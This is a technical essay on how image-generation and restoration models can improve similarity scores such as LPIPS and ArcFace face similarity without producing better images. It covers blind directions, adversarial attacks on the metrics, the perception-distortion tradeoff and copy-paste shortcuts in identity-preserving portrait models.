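Suppose a layer has only one kind of feature, the average of two neighbouring pixels. The reference is flat grey with the values (0.5, 0.5), so its feature is 0.5. An output of (1, 0) has the same feature, so the feature distance is zero even though both pixels are wrong. Repeated across the image, this error makes a pattern of alternating white and black pixels, and a loss that used only this layer would never correct it. A change like this, which alters the image but not the features, is a blind direction.

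LPIPS is more sensitive than the feature in this example. The first layer of VGG computes 64 features at every pixel from a 3 by 3 neighbourhood, and some of them respond to differences between neighbouring pixels. Adding one such feature to the example, even a weak one, is enough to penalize the alternating pattern. Let the second feature be 0.01 times the difference between the two pixels. The output (1, 0) now has a squared feature distance of 0.01² = 0.0001. An output of (1, 1) has pixel errors of the same size, but it moves the average from 0.5 to 1, so its squared distance is 0.25, which is 2,500 times as large.

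The same calculation works for a whole network. For a small change $u$ to the reference $x$, the distance is approximately

$$d(x, x+u) \approx \lVert J u \rVert^2 = u^\top J^\top J\, u$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian, a table of how much each feature changes when each pixel changes a little. Among all changes of the same total size, some direction has the lowest cost and another the highest. These are the eigenvectors of $J^\top J$ with the smallest and largest eigenvalues. The factor of 112 million that Kettunen and colleagues measured for LPIPS on small images is the ratio between the two costs. The gradient shrinks with the cost, so for errors of equal size, the correction along the cheapest direction is 112 million times weaker.

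Several steps in LPIPS allow an image to change with little or no effect on the score. VGG and AlexNet set negative responses to zero, so making a negative response more negative has no effect. Pooling layers then merge neighbouring grid points. LPIPS itself removes the overall strength of the features at each point and gives some channels a weight of zero. Because the score adds up differences from several layers, a change must have no effect at any of them to leave the score the same, which is much harder than having no effect at one.

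A loss that barely penalizes a pattern does little to remove it, but doesn't by itself push a model towards it. The pattern has to come from somewhere else, such as the way a network enlarges its feature maps, or a change to the weights that improves thousands of other features and leaves a faint grid behind. Zhang and colleagues link the checkerboards in super-resolution to feature maps that discard information and to the complexity of deep networks. Their losses included the image itself as a layer, so every pattern carried some penalty. A very small penalty therefore explains those checkerboards better than a true blind direction does.

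Squared pixel error penalizes all changes of the same size equally, whatever their direction in pixel space. Adding it to LPIPS therefore sets a minimum penalty for a change of a given size, but if the pixel error has a small weight, that minimum is too low to matter.

### Whether people can see the cheap changes

A metric can safely discard information that people also ignore. Ding and colleagues showed this by reducing a texture photograph to 1,475 numbers, the average of each feature channel over the whole image, and then adjusting random noise until its averages matched. The result looked like another sample of the same texture, although its pixels were different. An enormous number of changes to a texture image leave these averages the same, and people ignore most of those changes too.

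Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, tested whether image changes that barely affect VGG-16's features are also hard for people to see. For several layers of the network and each of six photographs, they computed which changes of a given size alter the layer's output least and most. They then measured how strong each change had to be before people could pick out the altered photograph 75% of the time. If a layer matched human vision, the change that affects it least would have to be much stronger than the change that affects it most before people noticed it.

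The early layers did moderately well on this test with ten observers. The deeper layers did worse, because people could easily see changes that barely affected those layers' features. The researchers suggest that training for object recognition may have made the deep layers insensitive to too many changes, or that the network's design may be the cause. Replacing VGG's pooling with a smoother kind, as DISTS also does, made no significant difference.

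Learning weights from human ratings didn't solve the problem either. Berardino and colleagues built a distance from all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, with one weight per layer, and fitted the weights to ratings of distorted photographs. On photographs outside the training set, its correlation with the ratings was 0.84, compared with 0.82 for a small model of early human vision with 12 adjustable parameters. In the test with 19 observers, however, the vision model predicted far better which changes people would notice, and the weighted VGG distance did somewhat worse than the early VGG layers alone. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) also concludes from this work that models can fit a set of ratings equally well and still differ greatly in which changes they score as mild or severe.

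The weighted VGG distance resembles LPIPS, but LPIPS normalises the features and has a weight for every channel, which could make it better or worse on this test.

*Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision* (Hammou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) compared 34 metrics, including LPIPS, with laboratory measurements of what people can see. One test used faint stripes on a plain grey background. People detect these most easily at a medium width, with 2 to 4 stripes per degree of the visual field, but LPIPS is most sensitive to a different width. Its agreement with human sensitivity was 0.39 with AlexNet and 0.29 with VGG, on a scale where higher is better. Plain pixel error, which treats all widths alike, scored 0.43, and MS-SSIM scored 0.68.

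LPIPS was much better at reproducing masking, the effect that makes a faint pattern harder to see on top of a busy one. When the background was random noise, LPIPS with VGG scored 0.90, the highest of all 34 metrics. The AlexNet version scored 0.84, and pixel error scored 0.47.

These results suggest that a visible fault is most likely to escape an LPIPS penalty in smooth areas such as sky, skin and plain walls. Nothing masks a pattern there, and LPIPS penalises some patterns too little and others too much. In textured areas such as hair or gravel, LPIPS tends to be insensitive to the same faults that people overlook. The noise that denoising networks trained on LPIPS sometimes left in smooth areas fits this explanation, although Hammou and colleagues tested artificial stripes and noise rather than the outputs of trained models.

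### Invisible changes with a large effect

A change too faint to see can shift the features a long way and raise LPIPS sharply. One likely reason is that LPIPS normalises the features at each grid point, so where they are weak, a very small change is enough to alter their proportions. Changing the features from (3, 4) to (4, 3) produces a distance of 0.08, and so does changing them from (0.03, 0.04) to (0.04, 0.03), although the second change is a hundred times smaller.

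Such directions matter for training because moving along them can lower the score as well as raise it. Suppose a feature's value equals the amount of real texture plus 100 times the strength of a faint artificial pattern. The reference has a texture of 1 and no pattern, so its value is 1. A blurred output has neither, so its value is 0. If the model adds the pattern at a strength of 0.01, the value rises to 1 and matches the reference, but the output is still blurred. In a real network, a pattern has to match thousands of features at once, so it can usually cancel only part of the difference.

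Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, measured how easily such changes can cause errors in LPIPS and other metrics. They used triplets from BAPPS, each with a reference patch and two distorted versions, and kept the 12,227 where every viewer had chosen the same version as closer to the reference. For each metric, they altered the closer version slightly until the metric scored it as more distant than the other. If the alteration is invisible, people would still choose the same version, so the metric is wrong.

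In one attack, the researchers repeatedly used the metric's gradient to adjust all the pixels, each by no more than about 4 of the 255 brightness levels. In another, they changed a single pixel and used only the metric's score to find it. To test transfer between metrics, they altered patches to fool LPIPS with AlexNet, first shifting pixels slightly and then adjusting their brightness, and gave the same patches to other metrics. The table shows the percentage of rankings that changed, counting only those the metric had right before the attack.

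| Metric | All pixels, slightly | One pixel | Patches altered to fool LPIPS (AlexNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel error | 24 | 43 | 12 |
| SSIM | 54 | 18 | 26 |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 78 | 82 | – |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 88 | 66 | 43 |
| DISTS | 21 | 67 | 33 |
| WaDIQaM | 100 | 31 | 11 |

The attacks easily changed LPIPS's rankings with either network. Pixel error is a useful baseline because it has no hidden weak points, and its ranking changes only when the two versions had similar scores before the attack. LPIPS's ranking changed more than three times as often under the same limit. DISTS's ranking held up about as well as pixel error's under the first attack, but not under the change to a single pixel.

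A metric can resist an attack on LPIPS simply because its weaknesses are different. WaDIQaM, a neural network trained on human ratings, was hardly affected by patches altered to fool LPIPS, but it failed every time when the attack used its own gradient. VGG and AlexNet are more alike, and the patches altered to fool LPIPS changed 43% of the VGG version's rankings, more than for any other metric Ghildyal and Liu tested.

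The patches were 64 by 64 pixels, so each pixel mattered more than it would in a photograph. On 256 by 256 pixel images from another collection, where at least 85% of people had agreed on the better version, the attack on all pixels still fooled LPIPS with AlexNet in 73% of cases and DISTS in 4%. The attacks transferred to other metrics much less often than they had with the patches. Images altered to fool the AlexNet version changed 11% of the rankings by the VGG version, 4% of those by DISTS and 0.4% of those by pixel error. The researchers judged by eye that the alterations were invisible and didn't ask viewers to repeat the comparisons, so a few may have been noticeable.

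All these attacks made a good image score worse, but a model that games LPIPS in training makes a bad image score better. Ghildyal and Liu tested this too. They altered the version that people had found less similar to the reference, and in 60% of cases LPIPS with AlexNet then scored it as the closer one. The average change was about 1.3 brightness levels. Making a bad image score better was harder than making a good one score worse.

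An experiment by appliedAI, a German AI institute, confirms that the choice of network matters. Without using LPIPS, the researchers altered photographs so that VGG-16 misclassified 99% of them. With VGG, the LPIPS scores for these changes were well above those for similar changes that left the classification correct, but with AlexNet the scores hardly differed. A second type of attack, which moves brightness from one pixel to another, affected all three versions of LPIPS, so using a different network offers only partial protection.

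Variants such as E-LPIPS and R-LPIPS were designed to reduce this vulnerability, but *BiRQA* (Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2026) still describes it as a pressing problem for neural metrics.

A super-resolution or deblurring network can't simply copy these attacks, because each attack computes its changes from the reference, which the network doesn't receive as input. The network has to find a change that lowers the score on average across all the references that could match its input. An autoencoder or image compressor does receive the reference, so it could in principle tailor the change to each picture, as an attack does.

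### A limit for even a perfect similarity score

Even if a score matched people's judgments of every pair of images and had no weak points, a model could still get a better average score by making less natural pictures.

Suppose a network enlarges portraits that are too small to show whether there is a mole on one cheek, and 40% of the people who fit a given input have one. An output scores 0 if it is right about the mole and 1 if it is wrong. A network that never draws the mole averages 0.40. A network that draws it at random in 40% of its outputs averages 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. The second network gets the worse score even though it produces moles as often as they occur in real faces.

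With a single mole, nobody could tell from one picture that anything was missing. But suppose there are 20 such details, including freckles, fine lines and stray hairs, each present in 40% of faces and independent of the others. The network with the best score leaves out all of them, which is right for each detail more often than not. But only 0.6²⁰ of real faces, or about 1 in 27,000, lack all 20, so even one output looks unusually smooth. A network trained on squared error would instead draw each detail faintly, which causes blur.

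Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that this problem is general. They distinguish two quantities. *Distortion* is the average dissimilarity between each output and its own original. *Perceptual quality* is how closely the outputs as a whole follow the distribution of natural images, whether or not any output resembles its original. If an ideal observer sees one image and has to say whether it is a real photograph or an output, the probability of a correct answer is

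$$p_{\text{success}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\text{TV}}(p_X, p_{\hat{X}})$$

where $p_X$ is the distribution of natural images, $p_{\hat{X}}$ is that of the outputs, and $d_{\text{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. With identical distributions, even an ideal observer can only guess.

The trade-off is the best perceptual quality that any method can reach at a given level of distortion $D$:

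$$P(D) = \min_{\text{average } \Delta \,\le\, D} \; d(p_X, p_{\hat{X}})$$

Here $\Delta$ is the dissimilarity between an output and its original, and $d$ measures the difference between two distributions, where 0 is best. The minimum is over all ways of producing an output from the damaged input that keep the average dissimilarity at or below $D$.

Blau and Michaeli prove that $P(D)$ never rises as $D$ grows. *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) explains that a stricter limit on distortion leaves fewer methods to choose from, so the best remaining one can't be more natural than before. If $d$ is convex, as most common measures are, $P(D)$ is also convex. Near the lowest possible distortion, a small further reduction then causes a large loss of naturalness.

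The theorems about the lowest-distortion end of the curve are more important. They assume that the input doesn't fully determine the original, which is normal in super-resolution, deblurring and denoising. If exactly one method has the lowest distortion, its outputs may follow the distribution of natural images in one setting, but an arbitrarily small change in the mix of images or the type of damage can destroy the match. No score can therefore guarantee natural outputs across different noise levels or tasks. If several methods tie for the lowest distortion, at least one of them produces an unnatural distribution. Blau and Michaeli give distances between VGG features as an example of a score that can have ties, because different images can have the same features, for example when they differ only along a blind direction.

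The result applies to SSIM, LPIPS and any other full-reference metric, though the conflict may be stronger for some than for others. For squared error, achieving perfect naturalness at most doubles the lowest possible error, a loss of about 3 decibels in PSNR. The uncertain hair pixel from the first section reaches this limit. Always predicting grey gives an expected squared error of 0.25, while choosing black or white at random gives 0.5. Blau and Michaeli prove no such limit for feature distances.

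They also plotted 16 super-resolution methods by distortion and by NIQE, a no-reference metric. No method did well on both, which left one corner of the chart empty. Among the methods closest to that corner, those with lower distortion had worse NIQE scores. This tradeoff also appeared when they measured distortion with VGG features, though it was milder than with pixel error. This evidence is weaker than the proof because NIQE only approximates naturalness and the methods date from 2018 or earlier.

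The trade-off doesn't make every fall in quality unavoidable, because a model that is far from the limit can improve on both quantities at once. Most training probably starts there. The theory also defines naturalness over the whole distribution, and Blau and Michaeli acknowledge that nobody knows which measure of the difference between distributions best matches human perception.

A better similarity score therefore can't replace a separate loss term for naturalness, such as an adversarial loss. Changing the weight of that term moves a model along the curve between accuracy and naturalness. Blau and Michaeli trained networks to remove noise from pictures of handwritten digits, using squared error plus an adversarial loss. As they increased the adversarial weight, the outputs went from blurred and accurate to sharp and less accurate. One of these networks had the same squared error as a method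 that always chose the most probable clean image, but its outputs were far closer to the distribution of real digits.

The same conflict exists in compression, where the encoder selects which information to discard. *Rethinking Lossy Compression* (2019) added file size to the analysis, and *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes the result as a trade-off among file size, distortion and perceptual quality.

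### A small network that improved LPIPS and made pictures worse

In *Applicability limitations of differentiable full-reference image-quality metrics*, Siniukov, Kulikov and Vatolin (2022) deliberately looked for faults in the scores, whereas the trade-off involves no such fault. They trained small networks to alter photographs before JPEG compression so that the compressed files would score better. They trained one for LPIPS and others for DISTS, VIF and HaarPSI, an older formula that compares local patterns of light and dark. Each network had 32,707 weights and took up 133 kilobytes, whereas VGG-16 has about 138 million weights.

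The procedure for each photograph was as follows:

1. The network alters the original photograph.
2. JPEG compresses the altered version.
3. The metric compares the result with the untouched original.
4. For comparison, JPEG also compresses the original directly, at the same setting, and the metric scores that version too.

The rounding in ordinary JPEG blocks the gradient, so the researchers trained with DiffJPEG, an imitation that lets the gradient through. They used 11,000 images for training and 1,500 for testing. With DiffJPEG at a very low quality setting, LPIPS improved for 97.8% of the test images. Average scores also improved with ordinary JPEG at a quality setting of 10 out of 100, by 18.9% for LPIPS, 20.4% for VIF, 6.3% for DISTS and 2.0% for HaarPSI.

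Siniukov and colleagues then showed 531 people pairs of compressed images and asked which image in each pair was better. They included two control questions with obvious answers to check that people were paying attention. The table compares how often the altered version scored better on the metric with how often participants preferred it.

| Target metric | Altered version better according to the metric (%) | Altered version better according to people (%) |
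|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 90.0 | 32.2 |
| VIF | 76.3 | 1.3 |
| DISTS | 73.8 | 22.4 |
| HaarPSI | 57.5 | 17.9 |

For LPIPS, the metric and the participants disagreed in more than half of the comparisons. The alteration wasn't bad in every case, since about a third of the choices went in its favour, but on balance it made the pictures worse while improving the score. (The paper also converts the votes into Bradley–Terry scores. These give the altered images the higher value, which contradicts both the percentages and the paper's own text, so the labels in that column are probably reversed.)

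Siniukov and colleagues describe DISTS as more resistant to gaming than LPIPS because the improvement in its score varied less from image to image. The average improvement was also smaller. But people chose the images altered for DISTS less often than those altered for LPIPS, so their choices don't support trusting DISTS more.

The researchers also checked whether other metrics could detect the gaming. PSNR and SSIM worked best, because they got worse when the network improved its target metric. DISTS didn't detect it in the network trained on LPIPS. The paper suggests that DISTS and LPIPS may be too similar in structure. Both compare VGG features, so a model trained on LPIPS can get a good DISTS score without producing better images.

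Low-contrast images gained the most in LPIPS and DISTS, while high-contrast images gained nothing. Normalisation is a plausible reason for the LPIPS result, since a faint alteration can change the proportions of weak features more easily than those of strong ones. The paper doesn't test this.

The researchers say only that they chose "several" image pairs, so the percentages may depend heavily on which photographs people saw, despite the large number of participants. The compression was also severe, and people might judge the alterations differently at the settings used for everyday photographs.

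Developers who compete on published scores have a reason to use such tricks. Siniukov and colleagues cite the AV1 video encoder, which has an option to tune its output for VMAF, a video quality metric from Netflix. The encoder's developers found that preprocessing let them reach the same VMAF score with 37.9% less data. That figure alone doesn't show how much of the saving viewers would notice.

### From deliberate cheating to ordinary training

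Siniukov and colleagues set out to game LPIPS, but they used gradient descent to find the alterations, just as one would to train any model on LPIPS. The experiment therefore shows that a single set of weights can exploit LPIPS on nearly all images, so no new attack is needed for each one. A very small network is enough, and the effect persists after a compression step that discards most of the fine detail.

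However, the training conditions made gaming unusually likely. The paper describes no pixel or adversarial loss that would have penalised the damage. The network also had few ways to improve the score by making the image look better, because JPEG compressed its output afterwards and the network couldn't restore what JPEG discarded. For a deblurring network, the easiest way to lower LPIPS may well be to sharpen the edges, which would explain why people liked the deblurring results. The risk of gaming probably grows later in training, when the network has already made the easy improvements and has to lower LPIPS in other ways.

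The 90.0% therefore isn't an estimate of how often an ordinary autoencoder or super-resolution model games LPIPS. To measure that, people would have to compare outputs from the same model at different stages of training, which would show whether they stop preferring the later outputs while LPIPS keeps falling. None of the studies above made that comparison.

There is closer evidence for FID, a different feature-based score. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) describes generators trained to match the feature statistics of real images, which FID also compares. In an early version with too narrow an objective, one model reached an FID of 2.09 and an Inception Score of 660, both of which would normally indicate excellent pictures. But the images had clear artifacts and unnatural colours, and a broader score that combines six networks got much worse, rising to 50.66. The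 researchers, who had not been trying to game the metrics, then trained on a wider range of features. They warn that the six-network score may be open to gaming too, and that only a comparison with human judgement can settle whether their better-scoring models look better.

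## How models raise face similarity without a better portrait

A face embedding leaves out lighting, fine skin texture and much else, so a model can get a higher face similarity score without producing a better portrait. The best-documented way to do this is to copy the reference photo. Detecting copying from the scores requires knowing how similar two real photos of the same person are.

### What two real photographs score

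*WithAnyone* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces MultiID-Bench, a test set of 435 cases for models that place given people in new pictures. Each case contains a real photo of one to four people (the target), a text prompt describing that photo, and a separate reference photo of each person. The model receives the prompt and the reference photos but not the target. The similarity score is the average cosine similarity from the face recognisers ArcFace, FaceNet and AdaFace.

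In the cases with one person, the reference and the target are two real photos of that person. Their average similarity is only 0.521 because pose, expression, make-up and lighting differ between the photos. Faces produced by InstantID, a model for personalised portraits, have an average similarity of 0.734 to the reference, so on average they are closer to the reference than the other real photo is. The 0.6 threshold in *LAFR* looks strict, because an average pair of real photos would fall below it.

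The natural score depends on the recogniser and the photographs. The 0.521 figure may also be slightly high, because Xu and colleagues used ArcFace to match faces in group photos to names and left out weak matches. Photos of the right person with low ArcFace similarity were therefore less likely to enter the test set.

A score above 0.521 doesn't prove copying. Suppose each unit-length embedding has two perpendicular parts, one shared by all photos of the person and one specific to the photo, and that the specific parts of different photos are unrelated. If the shared part has length $s$, two photos have a cosine similarity of $s^2$, so a similarity of 0.521 gives $s$ = 0.72. A generated face whose embedding contained only the shared part would have a similarity of 0.72 to every photo of the person without copying any of them.

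InstantID's similarity to the reference photo is close to that value, but its similarity to the target, another photo of the same person, is only 0.464. Its faces share something with the reference that the target lacks.

### Why training can reward copying

Developers can easily teach a model the copy-paste shortcut by accident, so that it reproduces the reference photo's pose, expression and lighting along with the person's identity. Most collections of face photos have only one picture of each person, so developers often crop the face from a training photo, give the model the crop as the reference, and train it to recreate the whole photo. The model can lower the loss most quickly by copying the crop into its original position. A new portrait of the same person with a different smile would get a higher loss, even if it matched the prompt.

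*Human Image Personalization with High-fidelity Identity Preservation* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2024) describes training a model, FlashFace, in two ways. When the reference and the target were different photos of the same person, the generated faces had a similarity of 63.7 to the reference, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. When the reference was a crop of the target, the similarity rose to 82.0. The higher figure is evidence, as the researchers say, that the design can preserve facial detail, but a developer who compared only these two numbers would choose the training method that encourages copying.

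Using different photos as the reference and the target doesn't remove the incentive to copy if the identity loss still compares the output with the reference. An exact copy then has an identity loss of 0, while the real target photo has an average loss of 1 − 0.521 = 0.479. If the loss compares the output with the target instead, the copy has an average loss of 0.479, and the model has to produce the face as it looks in the new scene to get a loss of 0.

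### Measuring copy-paste

FlashFace introduced an early measure of copying, the generated face's similarity to the reference photos minus its similarity to a target photo. The test covered 200 people, with four reference photos and one target photo each. InstantID scored 68.6 for similarity to the references and 52.6 for similarity to the target, a difference of 16.0. FlashFace scored 63.7 and 56.1, a difference of 7.6.

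However, FlashFace used all four reference photos, while InstantID used only one. With a single photo, FlashFace's similarity to the target fell to 40.1, well below InstantID's, and the difference rose to 9.8. FlashFace still copied less, but its lead in similarity to the target depended on the extra photos. Adding photos is a legitimate way to improve a portrait, because they help the model separate a person's features from details specific to one picture.

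A simple subtraction has the drawback that its maximum depends on the photos. If the reference and the target have a similarity of 0.8, an exact copy of the reference gets a difference of 0.2. If they have a similarity of 0.3, the same behaviour gets 0.7. Xu and colleagues correct for this by using angles and dividing by the angle between the two real photos:

$$M_{\text{CP}} = \frac{\theta_{gt} - \theta_{gr}}{\theta_{tr}}$$

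Here $\theta_{gt}$ is the angle between the generated face and the target, $\theta_{gr}$ the angle between the generated face and the reference, and $\theta_{tr}$ the angle between the target and the reference. A small minimum value for $\theta_{tr}$ prevents division by zero. The result is 1 for an exact copy of the reference, −1 for an exact match to the target, and 0 for a face equally far from both. Another real photo of the person should score about 0 on average.

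For InstantID, the average similarities of 0.464, 0.734 and 0.521 correspond to angles of about 62.4, 42.8 and 58.6 degrees. The formula gives (62.4 − 42.8) / 58.6 = 0.33. Xu and colleagues report 0.337 because they compute the score for each picture and then average the results.

This score needs to be read alongside similarity to the target, because a picture of a stranger is far from both photos and so also scores near 0. Xu and colleagues therefore rank a model on copy-paste only if its similarity to the target is above 0.40 for one person or 0.35 for several.

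Similarity to the target isn't enough by itself either. Xu and colleagues made it their main measure of likeness to penalise copying. But a program that returned the reference photo unchanged would score 0.521 on this measure, higher than any model they tested on single portraits.

### The trade-off across models

The table shows some of the results for cases with one person.

| Output | Similarity to reference | Similarity to target | Copy-paste |
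|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the reference | 1.000 | 0.521 | 0.999 |
| InstantID | 0.734 | 0.464 | 0.337 |
| UMO | 0.732 | 0.458 | 0.359 |
| PuLID | 0.705 | 0.452 | 0.315 |
| DreamO | 0.694 | 0.454 | 0.303 |
| GPT-4o | 0.579 | 0.425 | 0.178 |
| WithAnyone | 0.578 | 0.460 | 0.144 |
| OmniGen2 | 0.475 | 0.365 | 0.142 |
| UNO | 0.428 | 0.304 | 0.141 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 0.408 | 0.324 | 0.099 |

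Models whose outputs are more similar to the target usually copy more from the reference. Across the 14 models that Xu and colleagues compared with their own, the rank correlation between target similarity and copying is 0.89. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because the reference shows the same person as the target, so copying it also brings the output closer to the target. The correlation therefore doesn't mean that a good likeness requires copying.

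WithAnyone, the researchers' own model, is the exception. Its similarity to the target is almost the same as InstantID's, but its copy-paste score is less than half as high. *AnyPhoto* later reported a comparable balance on the same cases, with a similarity to the target of 0.448 and a copy-paste score of 0.176.

On pictures of three or four people, GPT-4o's average face similarity was 0.484 to the references and 0.445 to the targets, with a copy-paste score of only 0.048. Many of these pictures came from television series that were probably in its training data, and in one case it added a character who wasn't in any of the reference photos. The result therefore isn't a fair measure of how well GPT-4o works from a reference, but it suggests that the copy-paste score can distinguish a model that has learned a face from more than one photo from a model that duplicates the reference photo.

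Copying can also distort scores for clothes and backgrounds. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *AnyID*, compared video models on how well they preserved hairstyle, clothing and background when asked to. SkyReels-A2 had the highest automatic scores, 78.14 and 79.87 with two image networks, compared with 68.78 and 69.50 for AnyID. The researchers attribute SkyReels-A2's lead to copying, which sometimes extended to backgrounds it should have changed. When 20 people compared videos side by side on the same criteria, AnyID won more than 60% of its matchups with the other models. In interviews afterwards, many said they had considered naturalness.

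### How WithAnyone reduces copying

WithAnyone builds on FLUX, an existing image model, and relies mainly on better training data. Xu and colleagues collected about 500,000 group photos of celebrities whose names they could identify, along with hundreds of separate photos of each celebrity. They trained the model in four phases:

1. For 20,000 steps, the model recreates photos from their own faces, with a fixed and uninformative prompt.
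2. For another 40,000 steps, it does the same with full captions.
3. For 30,000 steps, half of the examples use one photo of a person as the reference and a different photo as the target.
4. For a final 10,000 steps, it trains on a smaller set of high-quality and stylised pictures.

The first two phases encourage copying, but they teach the model to use the reference face and can include people who have only one photo. The third phase reduces the benefit of copying.

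The training loss adds two identity terms, each weighted 0.1, to the ordinary diffusion loss. One is the usual identity loss, measured against the target. The researchers align the generated face with the facial positions in the target photo, so they don't need to run a face detector on blurred estimates. This lets them apply the loss at every noise level with a single run of the model.

The other term is a contrastive loss, which compares the right person with many wrong ones:

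$$L_{\text{CL}} = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(g,\,r)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{\cos(g,\,n_j)/\tau}}$$

Here $g$ is the embedding of the generated face, $r$ is that of a reference photo of the same person, and the $n_j$ are embeddings of other people's faces. The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the closest $n_j$ count. The loss falls when $g$ moves towards $r$ or away from the $n_j$. (The paper's appendix instead computes $r$ from the target photo, which would encourage copying the reference less.) A group of 32 training examples provides only 63 faces of other people, so the researchers add more from their photo collection to reach 4,096.

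They then removed parts of the method one at a time. The scores below match those for pictures of two people.

| Version | Similarity to reference | Similarity to target | Copy-paste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.551 | 0.405 | 0.161 |
| Without different-photo training | 0.625 | 0.406 | 0.239 |
| Face positions from the generated image | 0.549 | 0.385 | 0.175 |
| Only 63 strangers | 0.455 | 0.368 | 0.074 |
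| Trained only on FFHQ | 0.246 | 0.224 | 0.027 |

The version without different-photo training is the clearest case of a score rising with no gain in likeness. Its similarity to the reference is 0.074 higher than the full method's, but its similarity to the target is practically the same. The extra similarity comes from details of the reference photo, so a developer who chose between the two versions by similarity to the reference would pick the one that copies more.

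The last two rows show that a low copy-paste score can result from a poor likeness. With only 63 strangers in the contrastive loss, the model copies less but also produces a worse likeness. The version trained on FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 portraits, has the lowest copy-paste score because its faces barely resemble the person.

Ten people also ranked pictures from five models on 230 of the test cases. WithAnyone had the best average rank for likeness, natural variation, match to the prompt and overall appearance. But it scored lowest of all 15 models on an automatic measure of aesthetics for single portraits, so the measure was a poor guide to what these people liked.

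The rank correlation between people's judgements and the automatic scores was 0.45 for copy-paste and only 0.32 for identity similarity. Even an average of three recognisers is therefore a fairly weak guide to which of several portraits people will consider the best likeness. The model's own developers ran the study with few participants, whom they told to rank a picture higher if it looked less like a copy. The study shows that people can see the copying that the score measures, but it doesn't show that customers would object to it.

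### Tuning a model on an identity reward

Reward fine-tuning makes the incentive more direct. *UMO* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains finished models further to raise the face similarity between their outputs and the reference photos. It adapts ReFL, described earlier, by using this similarity as the score, and keeps the ordinary diffusion loss with a weight of 1.

With several people in a picture, the method first has to decide which generated face belongs to which reference. It considers the similarity of every possible pair and chooses the assignment with the highest total. The reward is then

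$$R = \frac{1}{MN}\left(\sum_{\text{matched}} \cos(f_j, r_k) - \sum_{\text{unmatched}} \cos(f_j, r_k)\right)$$

where $f_j$ is one of $N$ generated faces and $r_k$ is one of $M$ reference faces. Subtracting the unmatched pairs discourages the model from giving two people the same face.

Cheng and colleagues applied this method to two models, UNO and OmniGen2. On a test with one subject per picture, similarity to the reference rose from 47.91 to 80.89 for UNO and from 62.41 to 91.57 for OmniGen2. The new training photos can't explain much of the improvement. On pictures with several subjects, ordinary training on the same photos raised UNO's score from 31.82 to 33.94, while the full reward method raised it to 69.09.

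MultiID-Bench includes UMO and both original models, so it gives a before-and-after comparison on photos that Cheng and colleagues didn't choose. Xu and colleagues don't say which version of UMO they tested, so the table gives both possible starting points.

| Model | Similarity to reference | Similarity to target | Copy-paste |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNO | 0.428 | 0.304 | 0.141 |
| OmniGen2 | 0.475 | 0.365 | 0.142 |
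| UMO | 0.732 | 0.458 | 0.359 |

UMO has higher similarity to both the reference photo and the target photo than whichever model it started from, and more than twice the copy-paste score. When it started from UNO, similarity to the reference rose by 0.304 and similarity to the target by 0.154.

Copying more of the reference could produce a gain on the target about half as large as the gain on the reference. The two real photos have a similarity of 0.521, so moving a face's embedding towards the reference should raise its similarity to the target by roughly 0.521 times as much as its similarity to the reference. For a gain of 0.304 on the reference, the predicted gain on the target is 0.158, almost exactly the actual gain. If UMO started from OmniGen2, the predicted gain is 0.134, while the actual gain was 0.093. These scores therefore show no improvement beyond what copying would bring.

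Human judgements are better evidence that some of the gain is real. Cheng and colleagues asked experts and non-experts to rank pictures from several models, and UMO beat both original models on identity, match to the prompt, aesthetics and overall quality. A later version of the paper, *Scaling Multi-Identity Consistency for Image Customization via Multi-to-Multi Matching Paradigm* (2026), adds that identity improved the most. It also gives examples in which the tuned model changes a person's expression to laughing, yelling or sad when prompted, which a model that could only paste in the reference face couldn't do.

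The automatic scores for following the prompt changed little. When GPT-4.1 rated single-character pictures on how well they matched the prompt and the subject, the combined score rose from 6.72 to 6.77 for UNO and fell from 7.82 to 7.78 for OmniGen2. Xu and colleagues warn that models like GPT-4.1 are poor at telling individuals apart and are more sensitive to pose, expression and background. That bias is partly useful here, because a sharp drop in control over pose or expression would probably have shown up in the scores.

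The most likely explanation is that reward tuning had two effects. UNO often drew the wrong face, and UMO's faces look more like the right person, but they also copy more from the reference photo than the task requires. It would help to separate these effects if people compared each face with a photo of the same person that the model hadn't seen, since people who compare it with the reference may prefer a copy.

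### An ArcFace loss in face restoration

Copy-paste isn't a problem when a model restores a damaged portrait, because the aim is to reproduce one particular photo. But an ArcFace loss can still raise the face score while making other qualities worse. The 2026 version of *LAFR* tests this by changing the network used for the identity loss. The standard setup uses features from CLIP, a general image network, and also trains on pixel error, LPIPS and a separate loss on the shape of the face. The table compares this setup with one that uses ArcFace instead of CLIP and one with no identity loss.

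| Measure | CLIP identity loss | ArcFace identity loss | No identity loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace distance (lower is better) | 42.45 | 38.42 | 46.42 |
| PSNR (higher is better) | 26.26 | 25.92 | 26.28 |
| DISTS (lower is better) | 0.1795 | 0.1858 | 0.1886 |
| NIQE (lower is better) | 4.716 | 5.184 | 5.094 |
| Landmark error (lower is better) | 2.750 | 2.895 | 2.797 |

In *LAFR*, switching from CLIP to ArcFace improved the ArcFace distance but worsened every other metric. One of these was landmark error, which measures how far the eyes, nose, mouth and other facial points are from their positions in the original. The restored faces were therefore less accurate in shape, even though the recogniser scored them as more similar. *LAFR* calls the better ArcFace distance "metric leakage", because the model was trained on the same network that computed the score, and concludes that ArcFace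 should be used only for evaluation.

One explanation is that a restoration model has to get lighting, pose and texture right, but ArcFace ignores them. Aligning faces before comparing them may also contribute, because it keeps the loss from correcting a face that is slightly too large, tilted or out of place.

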